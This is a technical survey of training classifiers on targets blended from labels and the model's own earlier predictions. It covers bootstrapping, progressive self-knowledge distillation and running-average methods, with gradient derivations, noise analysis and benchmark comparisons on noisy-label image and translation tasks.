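# Training on a Model's Own Earlier Predictions: Blended and Running-Average Targets, Convergence, Stability and Reinforced Errors

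## Labels, soft targets and the idea of learning from one's own predictions

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Ordinary supervised training gives the model labeled examples and adjusts it until its outputs match the labels. A family of methods replaces part of each label, and in some cases eventually all of it, with the probabilities that the same model produced for the same example earlier in training. Published versions include bootstrapping, temporal ensembling, self-distillation and self-adaptive training. Some researchers wanted to reduce overfitting, and others wanted to limit the damage from wrong labels. A related line of work used the same technique to learn from unlabeled examples.

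### How a target steers training

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

These probabilities are the model's prediction, p. The target, t, is the distribution that training asks the model to match. A hard label, y, gives all probability to one class; a soft target spreads it over several. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch:

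loss = −Σ_k t_k log p_k

Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. Image classifiers like those discussed here often train for 100 to 300 epochs, so the network makes a long series of predictions for each example.

The methods all act through the derivative of this loss. Since log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j), and the target sums to one, the loss equals log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_k t_k z_k. If training treats the target as a constant, the derivative with respect to z_k is p_k − t_k, the prediction minus the target. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) adds that each entry of this gradient lies between −1 and 1. Backpropagation computes the gradients for the rest of the network from this vector.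 *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) derives the gradient for a deep network and points out that a wrong label can influence it only through the difference p − y, so changing the target changes everything that the label contributes.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, dog, cat and teapot, and its logits for a photograph of a dog are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). With the label "dog", p − y = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the dog logit and lowers the other two. A step of size 1 directly on the logits would raise the probability of "dog" to about 0.79. If the annotator clicked "cat" by mistake, then p − y = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), which is a much larger gradient and moves the logits in the wrong direction. The gradient from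 a wrong label is larger when the model is more confident in the right answer.

### Why a hard label can be a poor target

Mistakes of that kind are common in large datasets. Clothing1M has a million pictures from shopping websites, with labels generated from the surrounding text, and Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 38.5% of the labels are wrong. Some tasks may have no single right answer. *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of emotions in photographs of faces, on which human annotators may disagree.

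Even a correct hard label omits how similar the classes are. The vector (1, 0, 0) treats "cat" and "teapot" as equally bad answers for the dog, although Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025) observe in *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* that the two mistakes are different in kind. No finite set of logits can match the label exactly, because softmax gives a class probability 1 only in the limit of an infinite gap between its logit and the others. Training therefore keeps widening the gap, and the model grows overconfident.

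Knowledge distillation was one early answer. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small model, the student, to match the class probabilities of a large one, the teacher. The teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes are useful because they show which classes are similar. A picture of a BMW might get only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far higher one than of being a carrot. To give such small probabilities more influence, they divided the logits of both models by a temperature T before the softmax, which flattens the distribution. The gradient is still prediction minus target, now divided by T. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their small network made 146 test errors when trained on hard labels alone, and 74 when it also matched the soft targets of a large network that itself made 67. In another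 test, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected one output bias, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. They chose the correction on that same test set, which inflates the figure, but the student can only have learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

Label smoothing, from the same year, needs no teacher. It takes a small share ε from the label and spreads it evenly over all K classes: t = (1−ε)y + ε/K. With ε = 0.1, the target for the dog becomes roughly (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). The model matches this target when the dog logit exceeds each of the others by about 3.3, so training no longer pushes the gap towards infinity. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* reported an improvement of about 0.2 percentage points. The technique remains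 standard, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical ε. *MaxSup* (2025) proposes a remedy for one side effect, the collapse of the network's internal representations.

Label smoothing still gives wrong classes such as "cat" and "teapot" the same probability. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2020) described it in *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* as distillation from a teacher that assigns every class the same probability for every picture. If an earlier copy of the student replaces that teacher, the softening varies from one example to the next, as the title of *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) indicates.

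### Where the idea came from

Learning from one's own output is older than deep learning. In 1995 Yarowsky published an algorithm for deciding which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses, such as "plant" the organism or "plant" the factory. It trains a classifier on a few seed examples, uses it to label more sentences, and retrains it on the enlarged set, repeating until nothing changes. Its accuracy exceeded 96%. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) calls this general scheme self-training and counts it as the first form of semi-supervised learning, which uses both labelled and unlabelled data. It was less clear why the algorithm worked. *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm* (Abney, 2004) showed that several variants optimise the likelihood or a closely related objective, though the original algorithm was not one of them.

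Computational linguists called the procedure bootstrapping, after the phrase about pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps. The word has two other technical meanings, which do not apply here. In statistics, it means estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling a dataset, and in reinforcement learning, it means updating an estimate of future reward using other estimates.

Reed and colleagues applied the idea of learning from a model's own predictions to the training of a single deep network, calling it "bootstrapping" and crediting Yarowsky. They also used it on examples that already had labels, by blending each label with the model's current prediction. They warned that a learner too sceptical of its labels might become "a delusional agent".

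Two 2016 papers replaced the single prediction with a running average of predictions over epochs. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, wanted targets for unlabelled images, while Aghajanyan (2016), in *Soft Target Regularization*, wanted to reduce overfitting on labelled ones. Aghajanyan reasoned that a model's early mistakes, such as confusing German Shepherds with Belgian Shepherds, carry information about which classes resemble each other. Overfitting later removes this information, but an average of past predictions keeps it. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, averaged the model's weights instead of its predictions.

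In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues returned to separate training runs, with a finished model teaching a fresh copy of itself, and found that the students beat their teachers. Wrong labels then became a main concern in work by Liu and colleagues, in *Self-Adaptive Training* by Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), and in *SELC* by Lu and He (2022). Adelöw and colleagues have since recast the running average as Bayesian updating, treating each prediction as evidence about the example's true class distribution.

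### A common form, and a key to the symbols

Most of these targets fit one formula:

t = (1−γ)y + γ · (earlier prediction)

The prediction weight, γ, is the share of the target that comes from the model. If the model's earlier prediction for the dog labelled "cat" was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and γ = 0.5, the target becomes (0.3, 0.65, 0.05), and p − t = (0.4, −0.45, 0.05). The pull towards "cat" has dropped from 0.8 to 0.45 without anyone identifying the label as wrong. Kim and colleagues split this gradient into (1−γ)(p − y), the ordinary pull towards the label, and γ(p − earlier prediction), a pull back towards the model's earlier prediction.

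The earlier prediction can be a single one or a running average, m, which the method updates by m ← αm + (1−α)p. The memory, α, is the share of the old average kept at each update. A target is anchored if the label keeps a fixed share, as in t = (1−γ)y + γm. An unanchored target starts as the label, and predictions gradually replace it through the update t ← αt + (1−α)p. Lu and He calculated that the label's share after k updates is α^k. At α = 0.9, that share is 35% after ten epochs and about 0.5% after fifty, as if γ rose towards 1 automatically. Many methods begin with a burn-in, a number of epochs on the labels alone, because the first predictions are close to guesses.

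Laine and Aila, Tarvainen and Valpola, and Liu and colleagues keep the label in one loss term and put the earlier predictions in a second. If both terms were cross-entropies, their weighted sum would be equivalent to using a blended target, because cross-entropy is linear in the target t. These methods instead use a squared error or another function for the second term, so they resemble target blending less closely.

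| Method | Age of the prediction | Share of the original label | What the method averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | current step | fixed | nothing |
| Kim and colleagues | one epoch | falls during training to a chosen floor | nothing |
| Aghajanyan | all epochs since burn-in, recent ones weighing most | fixed | predictions |
| Laine and Aila | all earlier epochs, recent ones weighing most | separate loss term | predictions |
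| Liu and colleagues | all epochs so far, recent ones weighing most | separate loss term | predictions |
| Huang and colleagues | all epochs since burn-in, recent ones weighing most | shrinks towards zero | predictions |
| Lu and He | all epochs since burn-in, recent ones weighing most | shrinks towards zero | predictions |
| Adelöw and colleagues | all earlier epochs, recent ones weighing most | shrinks towards zero | predictions |
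| Tarvainen and Valpola | current step, from an averaged copy of the model | separate loss term | weights |
| Furlanello and colleagues | end of the previous training run | depends on the version | nothing |

The papers use α for different quantities. Laine and Aila use it for the memory, while Kim and colleagues use it for the prediction weight. Huang and colleagues use it first for the label's share, in a simple version that they discard, and then for the memory. The next table gives each paper's own symbol for the memory and the prediction weight.

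| Paper | Its symbol for memory (α here) | Its symbol for prediction weight (γ here) |
|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | none | 1 − β |
| Laine and Aila | α | none; w(t) scales a separate loss term |
| Aghajanyan | β | γ |
| Tarvainen and Valpola | α, applied to weights | none; a consistency weight scales a separate loss term |
| Huang and colleagues | α | 1 − α in the simple version, none in the final one |
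| Liu and colleagues | β | none; λ scales a separate loss term |
| Kim and colleagues | none | α |
| Lu and He | α | none |
| Adelöw and colleagues | γ, approximately | none |

The last row is approximate because Adelöw and colleagues weight the old target by a running count of evidence. With the settings they used for convolutional networks on the smaller image datasets, the effective memory starts near 0.999 and gradually falls towards their γ of 0.99.

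### Three meanings of "stability"

Authors often credit these methods with stability, and they do not all mean the same property.

One meaning is that the target for a given example changes little from epoch to epoch. Laine and Aila averaged predictions because a single evaluation is noisy. Training randomly distorts the images and switches off parts of the network, so the same image gets a different prediction each time. Wrong labels also make predictions change. Lu and He describe a bird image labelled "airplane". Training on correctly labelled birds moves the model's prediction towards "bird", while training on mislabelled ones moves it back, so a target copied from a single epoch may favour the wrong class.

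Training can become unstable when a model's predictions become targets that shape its next predictions. In the simpler of their two methods, Laine and Aila compared two predictions from the same training step. They found that the weight on this comparison had to rise slowly, and they spread the increase over 80 epochs. When it rose too fast, the network easily got stuck in a degenerate solution that did not classify the data meaningfully.

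In the third sense, a method is stable if its test accuracy does not decline late in training. A network trained on partly wrong labels tends to learn the correct pattern first and fit the individual mistakes later (memorisation), and its accuracy on new data peaks and then declines. Huang and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, after randomising 40% of the labels.

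A method can have one of these properties and lack another. Hard labels are steady targets because they never change, but training on them produces the late decline. A collapsed network that produces the same output for every image also supplies very steady targets.

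## Mixing the label with a single prediction, from now or from the epoch before

Bootstrapping blends each label with the network's prediction from the same training step, so it doesn't need to store predictions. Reed and colleagues expected the network's predictions to become more trustworthy during training, so that they could partly override a label that conflicted with what the network had learned from similar images.

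### Soft and hard bootstrapping

The method has two versions. The soft version mixes the label with the full set of predicted probabilities:

loss_soft = −Σ_k [(1−γ)y_k + γp_k] log p_k

The hard version replaces the p inside the brackets with z, a vector that gives all probability to the class the model currently ranks first:

loss_hard = −Σ_k [(1−γ)y_k + γz_k] log p_k

For the earlier photograph of a dog, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for dog, cat and teapot and the wrong label "cat", soft bootstrapping with γ = 0.05 gives the target (0.035, 0.96, 0.005). Hard bootstrapping with γ = 0.2 gives (0.2, 0.8, 0). These values of γ worked best in the MNIST experiments described below. The two versions are the ends of a family in which training multiplies the logits by a factor before computing the probabilities that enter the target. A factor of 1 gives the soft version, and an infinite factor gives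 the hard one. Reed and colleagues did not test any factors in between.

They compare the procedure to expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting models with hidden variables. Here the hidden variable is the true class of each example. The E-step estimates it by mixing the label with the prediction, and the M-step adjusts the network to predict that estimate better.

The comparison is loose, because an exact E-step would use Bayes' rule, multiplying the model's probability for each class by the chance that an example of that class receives the observed label. Suppose annotators pick the right class 80% of the time and each of the two wrong classes 10% of the time. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly, and the label is "cat", Bayes' rule makes "dog" about 96% likely. A blend with γ = 0.2 gives "dog" at most 20%, however confident the model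 is.

### What bootstrapping achieved

In their tests on digits and faces, Reed and colleagues first trained each network on the labels alone, then switched to blended targets. They compared this burn-in to the seed rules in Yarowsky's algorithm.

The MNIST experiments corrupted the labels with a fixed random permutation of the ten digits, applied to each example with a chosen probability. The best label weight was 0.95 for soft bootstrapping and 0.8 for hard bootstrapping. The best results came from a third method, which learned an explicit table of how often each true class received each label and also had to reconstruct the input from the predicted classes. Hard bootstrapping came close to it without modeling the noise. Soft bootstrapping helped a little at high noise levels but was only slightly better than ordinary training overall.

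The pattern was similar on the Toronto Faces Database, which has 4,178 photographs, each labelled with one of seven emotions. Ordinary training reached 85.3% accuracy, the soft version 85.6%, and both the hard version and the reconstruction method 86.8%.

The largest gain came in detecting people in images, where the network assigns a confidence to each of many candidate locations. Annotators had not marked every person, so ordinary training penalised the network for correctly finding an unmarked one. Average precision, which summarises how well a detector trades missed objects against false alarms, rose from 30.9% with ordinary training to 43.6% with soft bootstrapping and 44.6% with hard bootstrapping. A simpler existing method, which dropped the four most confident locations from the loss, had already achieved most of this improvement, reaching 44.1%. On a harder task with 200 kinds of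 object, hard bootstrapping raised mean average precision only from 39.8% to 40.3%.

Later results on noisy labels were weaker. In their 2020 paper on early-learning regularisation, Liu and colleagues re-ran bootstrapping with five draws of the label noise. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, bootstrapping reached 82.23% accuracy and plain cross-entropy 81.88%, each with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Across all eight CIFAR-10 noise settings, bootstrapping ranged from 0.75 points below cross-entropy to 1.10 points above it.

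On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the results were more mixed. Compared with cross-entropy, bootstrapping lost 2.7 points at 60% symmetric noise and gained 3.5 at 80%. It gained at every level of asymmetric noise, by up to 2.9 points. These comparisons are not perfectly controlled, because Liu and colleagues took the cross-entropy figures from an earlier paper. Their results table also lists the method only as "Bootstrap", without separating the soft and hard versions.

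### Why the soft version does so little

A target that contains the model's own output raises a question that hard labels do not: does backpropagation treat the target as a constant, or does it also differentiate through it? The EM reading implies a constant, since the M-step fits the network to an estimate that is already fixed. The gradient with respect to the logits is then the prediction minus the target:

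p − [(1−γ)y + γp] = (1−γ)(p − y)

Because the prediction cancels out of its own target, the gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by the same number for every example and every class. Training with γ = 0.05 is therefore the same as ordinary training with a 5% smaller learning rate, except that any weight decay becomes slightly stronger by comparison. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, largely cancel this reduction in step size. The gradient for an example still vanishes only when p = y, so a flexible network that trains for long enough still memorises the wrong labels.

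If gradients do flow through the target, the loss splits into two parts:

loss_soft = (1−γ)(−Σ_k y_k log p_k) + γH(p), where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

H(p) is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when the model is certain. Minimising it makes the model more confident. Reed and colleagues point out this equivalence and note that earlier researchers used the same penalty to learn from unlabelled data. *Temporal Calibrated Regularization for Robust Noisy Label Learning* (2020) derives the gradient. In the notation used here, the entropy term contributes γp_k(−log p_k − H(p)) to the gradient for class k.

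For the dog photograph, H(p) is about 0.80. At γ = 0.05, the entropy term contributes (−0.016, 0.008, 0.008) to the gradient, which raises the "dog" logit and lowers the other two. The wrong label contributes 0.95 × (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) = (0.665, −0.76, 0.095), so the entropy term offsets only about a fortieth of the label's push against "dog". The entropy term doesn't depend on the label, so if the model had ranked "teapot" first, the term would have made the model more confident in "teapot".

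This analysis fits the MNIST and Toronto results, but not the person detector. The detection loss is a separate two-way cross-entropy at each location, so a constant target again multiplies every gradient by the same factor. That scaling should not lift average precision from 30.9% to 43.6%. The entropy term could help, because it raises any confidence already above one half, including confidence in people the annotators missed. But γ would have to be at least about 0.78 to outweigh the label at those locations. Reed and colleagues do not give the weight they used for detection, so the cause of the gain remains unclear.

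The hard version behaves differently because z is not equal to p. A small change in the logits does not alter which class comes first, except at a tie, so no gradient flows through z and there is no entropy term. The gradient is

(1−γ)(p − y) + γ(p − z)

When the model's first choice agrees with the label, z = y and this is the full ordinary gradient. When they disagree, one part pushes the prediction toward the label and the other toward the model's first choice. For the dog labelled "cat", with γ = 0.2, the gradient falls from (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) to (0.5, −0.6, 0.1). The sum of its absolute values drops from 1.6 to 1.2, while the sum for the same photograph with the correct label stays at 0.6. Hard bootstrapping therefore reduces the influence of labels that differ from the model's first choice, relative to labels that match it. Soft bootstrapping scales down both gradients by the same factor,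 so their ratio doesn't change.

The hard version discounts every label that differs from the model's top prediction, including correct labels on pictures that the model has got wrong. When γ is below one half, the target still gives most of its probability to the label, so a network trained on the dog photograph alone would drift towards "cat". Once "cat" became its top prediction, the target would give all its probability to that wrong label. In practice, correctly labelled pictures of similar dogs can slow or prevent this drift, because the network uses the same weights for all examples.

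Another way to make the soft version useful is to give each example its own γ. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) observes that a fixed γ does not stop a network from fitting wrong labels, and that a γ as small as 0.05 can barely correct them. Mislabelled examples tend to have higher losses, so after each epoch the method uses a statistical model of the losses to estimate the probability that each example is mislabelled. That probability becomes the example's γ. This "dynamic" bootstrapping did better than the fixed kind. The formula above suggests that, with a constant target, it helps because the factor 1−γ now differs between examples, which reduces the influence of the suspicious labels.

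### Taking the prediction from the previous epoch

The cancellation above happens only because the prediction in the target is the one the model is making at that moment. An older prediction does not cancel. Kim and colleagues use the prediction from the previous epoch and call their method progressive self-knowledge distillation, or PS-KD. With a subscript t for the epoch number, the target is

(1−γ_t)y + γ_t p_{t−1}

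The early predictions are poor, so the prediction weight starts near zero and grows linearly. The weight at epoch t is γ_t = γ_T × t/T, where T is the total number of epochs. The final weight γ_T is the only new setting to tune. The CIFAR-100 experiments used 300 epochs and γ_T = 0.8, so γ reached 0.2 at epoch 75 and 0.4 at epoch 150.

A training program can either save the old predictions to disk during each epoch or keep the previous epoch's model in memory and run it alongside the current one. Kim and colleagues used the second method for translation, where storing a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every position would be impractical.

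The gradient is

(p_t − y) − γ(p_{t−1} − y)

This is the ordinary gradient minus a fraction of the ordinary gradient from one epoch ago. If the prediction has not changed since then, the expression reduces to (1−γ)(p − y), as in soft bootstrapping. Any other effect of the method must come from the change in the prediction between epochs. *Temporal Calibrated Regularization*, which addresses noisy labels, derives a gradient of the same form.

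Kim and colleagues argue that the method shifts attention to examples that the model finds hard. Their argument compares the size of the gradient with and without the old prediction. From here on, let p_t stand for the probability of the labelled class alone. In ordinary training, the gradient for that class is p_t − 1, and the gradients for the other classes are their probabilities, which add up to 1 − p_t. The absolute values therefore sum to 2(1−p_t). With PS-KD, the labelled class has the gradient −[(1−p_t) − γ(1−p_{t−1})], and every other class i has p_{t,i} − γp_{t−1,i}. As long as none of these last terms is negative, the absolute values sum to

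2(1−p_t) − 2γ(1−p_{t−1})

Dividing by the ordinary total gives the factor by which PS-KD rescales the gradient:

1 − γ(1−p_{t−1})/(1−p_t)

The fraction is the model's error an epoch ago divided by its error now. Suppose γ = 0.2. On an easy example, the probability of the labelled class rises from 0.60 to 0.90 in one epoch. The error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, so the fraction is 4 and the factor is 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.20. On a hard example, the probability rises only from 0.10 to 0.12, so the fraction is 0.90/0.88, or about 1.02, and the factor is about 0.80. The hard example's gradient is about 9 times as large as the easy one's in ordinary training, and about 35 times as large with PS-KD.

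This derivation depends on the condition that no term for a wrong class is negative, which means

γ ≤ the smallest value of p_{t,i}/p_{t−1,i} over all wrong classes i

In other words, no wrong class may have lost too much of its probability since the last epoch. In the easy example, if all the wrong classes shrank in proportion, each kept a quarter of its probability, so the condition holds at γ = 0.2 and fails at γ = 0.3. At γ = 0.3, the target gives the labelled class 1 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.88, below the 0.90 the model already predicts. The gradient for the labelled class becomes +0.02, so gradient descent lowers its logit. Training now pulls the prediction back towards its value in the previous epoch, even though it had moved in the right direction.

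Kim and colleagues use the condition to justify their schedule. Predictions change fast early in training, so γ must be small. Later, the ratios move closer to 1, which allows a larger γ. But near the end, at γ = 0.8, the condition requires every one of the 99 wrong classes in CIFAR-100 to keep at least 80% of its probability from one epoch to the next, on every example. Randomly cropping and flipping the images makes predictions fluctuate, so the condition probably fails often.

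When it fails, PS-KD slows rapid changes in confidence. At γ = 0.8, training pulls back any prediction whose error has shrunk by more than a fifth since the previous epoch. This slowing may account for some of the method's benefits, separately from any focus on hard examples. As evidence for that focus, Kim and colleagues tracked 100 training examples that were classified correctly fewer than 50 times in 300 epochs. They report that PS-KD kept learning from these examples and was less overconfident on them than the alternatives, but this result would be expected under either explanation.

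The focus on hard examples is a drawback when some labels are wrong. The formula measures error against the label, so a mislabelled picture that the model classifies correctly counts as hard and keeps most of its gradient.

### Accuracy and calibration with PS-KD

Kim and colleagues trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-100 and averaged three runs for each. They measured error rate and calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

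| Network | Error, labels only | Error, label smoothing | Error, PS-KD | Calibration error, labels only | Calibration error, label smoothing | Calibration error, PS-KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.18 | 20.94 | 20.82 | 11.84 | 10.79 | 1.77 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.75 | 19.84 | 19.43 | 10.02 | 3.43 | 6.92 |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.05 | 19.80 | 18.73 | 7.34 | 3.76 | 3.71 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 18.65 | 17.60 | 17.28 | 4.17 | 22.14 | 9.15 |
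| PyramidNet-200 | 16.80 | 17.82 | 15.49 | 8.04 | 3.46 | 1.83 |

PS-KD has the lowest error on every network. On ResNet-18 it lowers the error by 3.36 points, but that is only 0.12 more than label smoothing, which softens every label the same way regardless of the picture. The past predictions add more on DenseNet-121, and on PyramidNet-200, where label smoothing raises the error.

Calibration results are less consistent. The calibration error almost disappears on ResNet-18 but more than doubles on ResNeXt-29. On ResNet-101 it falls by less than a third, and label smoothing does better. Kim and colleagues had tuned γ_T on ResNet-18 and reused that value for the other networks. When they lowered it to 0.7 for ResNeXt-29, the error dropped to 6.3%, still above the 4.17% from ordinary training. ResNeXt-29 was already well calibrated, so the targets may have softened its predictions too much.

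PS-KD's advantage over label smoothing is clearer on another measure of confidence, the area under the risk-coverage curve. This area is low when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so that discarding the least confident predictions would remove most of the mistakes. PS-KD lowered it on all five networks. On ResNet-101, it fell from 55.5 to 49.0 with PS-KD but rose to 95.8 with label smoothing.

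PS-KD also combined well with other ways of reducing overfitting. Cutout, which hides a random patch of each training image, lowered PyramidNet-200's error from 16.80% to 16.05%, and adding PS-KD lowered it further to 14.82%. In the combined runs, each image in a batch received either Cutout or the softened target, chosen at random.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 had an error of 22.19% with labels only, 21.73% with label smoothing and 21.41% with PS-KD. Its calibration error was 3.84%, 3.91% and 2.51%, respectively. Kim and colleagues also used the ImageNet networks as the starting point for an object detector, which had a mean average precision of 78.26% with ordinary pretraining, 78.44% with label smoothing and 79.50% with PS-KD. An epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million images, so a prediction from the previous epoch comes from a noticeably different model. Kim and colleagues suspected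 that predictions half an epoch old would work better, but did not test this.

The same kind of target applies to machine translation, where the model classifies one word or word fragment at a time. The results are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better).

| Translation task | Labels only | Label smoothing | PS-KD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT15, English to German | 28.5 | 29.3 | 30.0 |
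| IWSLT15, German to English | 34.6 | 35.6 | 36.2 |
| Multi30k, German to English | 29.0 | 29.3 | 32.3 |

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Adelöw and colleagues ran the most useful recent test, using PS-KD as one of the baselines for their own method. They tuned each method on a validation set with one network and compared the methods on ten combinations of dataset and network. PS-KD was more accurate than ordinary training on all ten, by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points, and more accurate than label smoothing on eight.

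The two exceptions were both on ImageNet. Label smoothing reached 79.48% accuracy and PS-KD 79.18% with a ResNet-152, and 77.93% and 77.83% with a DenseNet-264. This reverses the order Kim and colleagues found, but the training differed. Adelöw and colleagues trained for 200 epochs instead of 90 and set the final prediction weight to only 0.3. Neither method therefore has a reliable advantage in accuracy on ImageNet.

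Adelöw and colleagues also collected published calibration results for a small network, WideResNet-40-1, on CIFAR-100. Ordinary training gave 70.04% accuracy and a calibration error of 11.16%. Label smoothing cut the calibration error to 1.30% but barely changed the accuracy (70.07%). PS-KD raised the accuracy to 72.56%, with a calibration error of 3.73%. Together with the ResNet-101 result above, this means that PS-KD usually improves on ordinary training but is not always the best choice for calibration.

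Their experiments also give weak evidence that a delay of a whole epoch is better than a delay of a single step. One competing method takes its soft targets from the previous mini-batch, the small group of examples that the network processes in one step. Adelöw and colleagues suggest that such targets may have limited effect because they come from an almost identical model. PS-KD was more accurate than this method on eight of the ten combinations, and slightly less accurate on the two that used TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The evidence is weak because the methods also differ in other ways, including the loss and the length of training.

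Corn and Weinshall (2026), in *VISTA*, call PS-KD the most competitive baseline among the self-distillation methods they compare on CIFAR-100. They describe it as averaging all earlier predictions, although it uses only those from the previous epoch. Their own method combines predictions from many epochs, giving more weight to earlier versions of the model that correctly classify validation examples which more accurate versions miss. It then mixes the result with the label using a growing γ. With a ResNet-18, it reached 80.25% accuracy, against the 79.18% Kim and colleagues reported for PS-KD. But Corn and Weinshall copied the competing results from earlier papers, and their own network reached 78.66% with ordinary training and early stopping, compared with 75.82% for Kim and colleagues. Because the baselines differ by more than the methods do, the comparison does not establish which method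 is better.

*A Layered Self-Supervised Knowledge Distillation Framework for Efficient Multimodal Learning* (2025) still uses the target in its original form, softening labels with the previous epoch's predictions for both the main classifier and extra classifiers attached to earlier layers of the network.

Besides delay, extra information can make a model's target differ from its current prediction. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is a slowly updated copy of a language model that is given the complete reference answer in its prompt. Its probabilities for each next word become the targets for the model itself, which is given only the question and the answer so far. Ordinary fine-tuning instead treats each word of the reference answer as a hard label. Across four models, average accuracy on four new tasks was 0.6 to 1.8 percentage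 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to the probability that the teacher leaves on plausible alternative words, not to smoothing in general.

A target from a single past epoch contains all the noise of that one prediction. Soft bootstrapping avoids this problem only by cancelling out its own effect. Adelöw and colleagues model each prediction as a stable value plus independent noise with variance σ², caused mainly by the random cropping of the image. The PS-KD target then has variance γ²σ², which is 0.64σ² at the end of training with γ_T = 0.8. A smaller γ would reduce the noise, but also the past prediction's contribution.

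## Keeping a running average of past predictions

Averaging predictions over many epochs removes most of the noise found in a target built from a single epoch. The average also lags behind the model's current predictions, and in some methods it eventually replaces the label. The memory parameter α controls all of these effects.

### Noise, delay and overturned labels

The update m ← αm + (1−α)p gives the newest prediction a weight of 1−α, the one before it α(1−α), the one before that α²(1−α), and so on. Suppose again that each prediction contains independent noise with variance σ². The variance of a weighted sum of independent terms depends on the squares of the weights, so the average has variance

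(1−α)²(1 + α² + α⁴ + …)σ² = σ²(1−α)/(1+α)

At α = 0.9, the variance of the running average is about 5% of σ², but the average includes older predictions. If the newest prediction has age zero, the weighted mean age of all the predictions in the average is α/(1−α), or 9 epochs at α = 0.9. When the model's prediction for an image changes, the average takes 7 epochs to move more than halfway to the new value.

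Successive predictions are correlated because they come from the same network with slightly different weights, so averaging them reduces noise less than it would if they were independent. Adelöw and colleagues measured the correlation on CIFAR-10. At each epoch they made two differently cropped copies of every image, which let them separate the noise due to cropping from differences that persist across epochs. The noise in consecutive epochs had a correlation of about 0.07, which shrank as the epochs got further apart. Weak correlations add up over many epochs, and if all of them are positive, the measurements imply that roughly 8% of the variance remains at α = 0.9.

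Averaging past predictions does not correct a mistake that the model repeats. If a network classifies the same image of a dog as a cat at every epoch, the averaged prediction will also be "cat".

In an unanchored target, α also determines how quickly the label's weight decays, which is α^k after k updates. If the model keeps giving the labelled class a probability near zero, the target's probability for that class is little more than α^k. The last two columns of the table apply to this case.

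| Memory α | Share of independent noise variance left | Mean age of contents, in updates | Updates until a rejected label loses its majority | Updates until it falls below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 2.3 | 2 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 9 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 99 | 69 | 459 |

A less confident model takes longer to correct a wrong label. For the dog labelled "cat", with a steady prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and α = 0.9, "dog" overtakes "cat" in the target after 11 updates. This assumes that the model keeps predicting "dog" throughout, even though training on the target still pulls it towards "cat".

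With an anchored target and γ = 0.5, by contrast, the target for the mislabelled dog is (0.5, 0.5, 0) even if the average reaches (1, 0, 0). The label always keeps at least half the weight, so no number of confident predictions can outweigh it. This protects correct labels from a confidently mistaken model, but it also means that a wrong label always remains in the target.

### SoftTarget regularisation

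The anchored version came first, in Aghajanyan's SoftTarget regularisation. The network trains for two epochs on the labels alone, and its predictions for every training example then become the starting values of the average. After that, the algorithm repeatedly updates the average with fresh predictions at α = 0.7, forms the target t = 0.5y + 0.5m, and trains on that target for two epochs. Because the average changes only every second epoch, the predictions in it have a mean age of about 4.7 epochs.

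Aghajanyan kept the burn-in short so that the first predictions would still show which classes resemble each other. Training for longer on each target made the regularisation stronger at first, but the network eventually overfit the soft targets too.

SoftTarget's clearest benefit was a lower test loss late in training. On MNIST, a network with six hidden layers of 256 units had a test loss of 0.334 after 100 epochs of ordinary training and 0.092 with SoftTarget. Across the nine networks in the results table, the loss at epoch 100 ranged from 0.138 to 0.334 with ordinary training and from 0.068 to 0.105 with SoftTarget.

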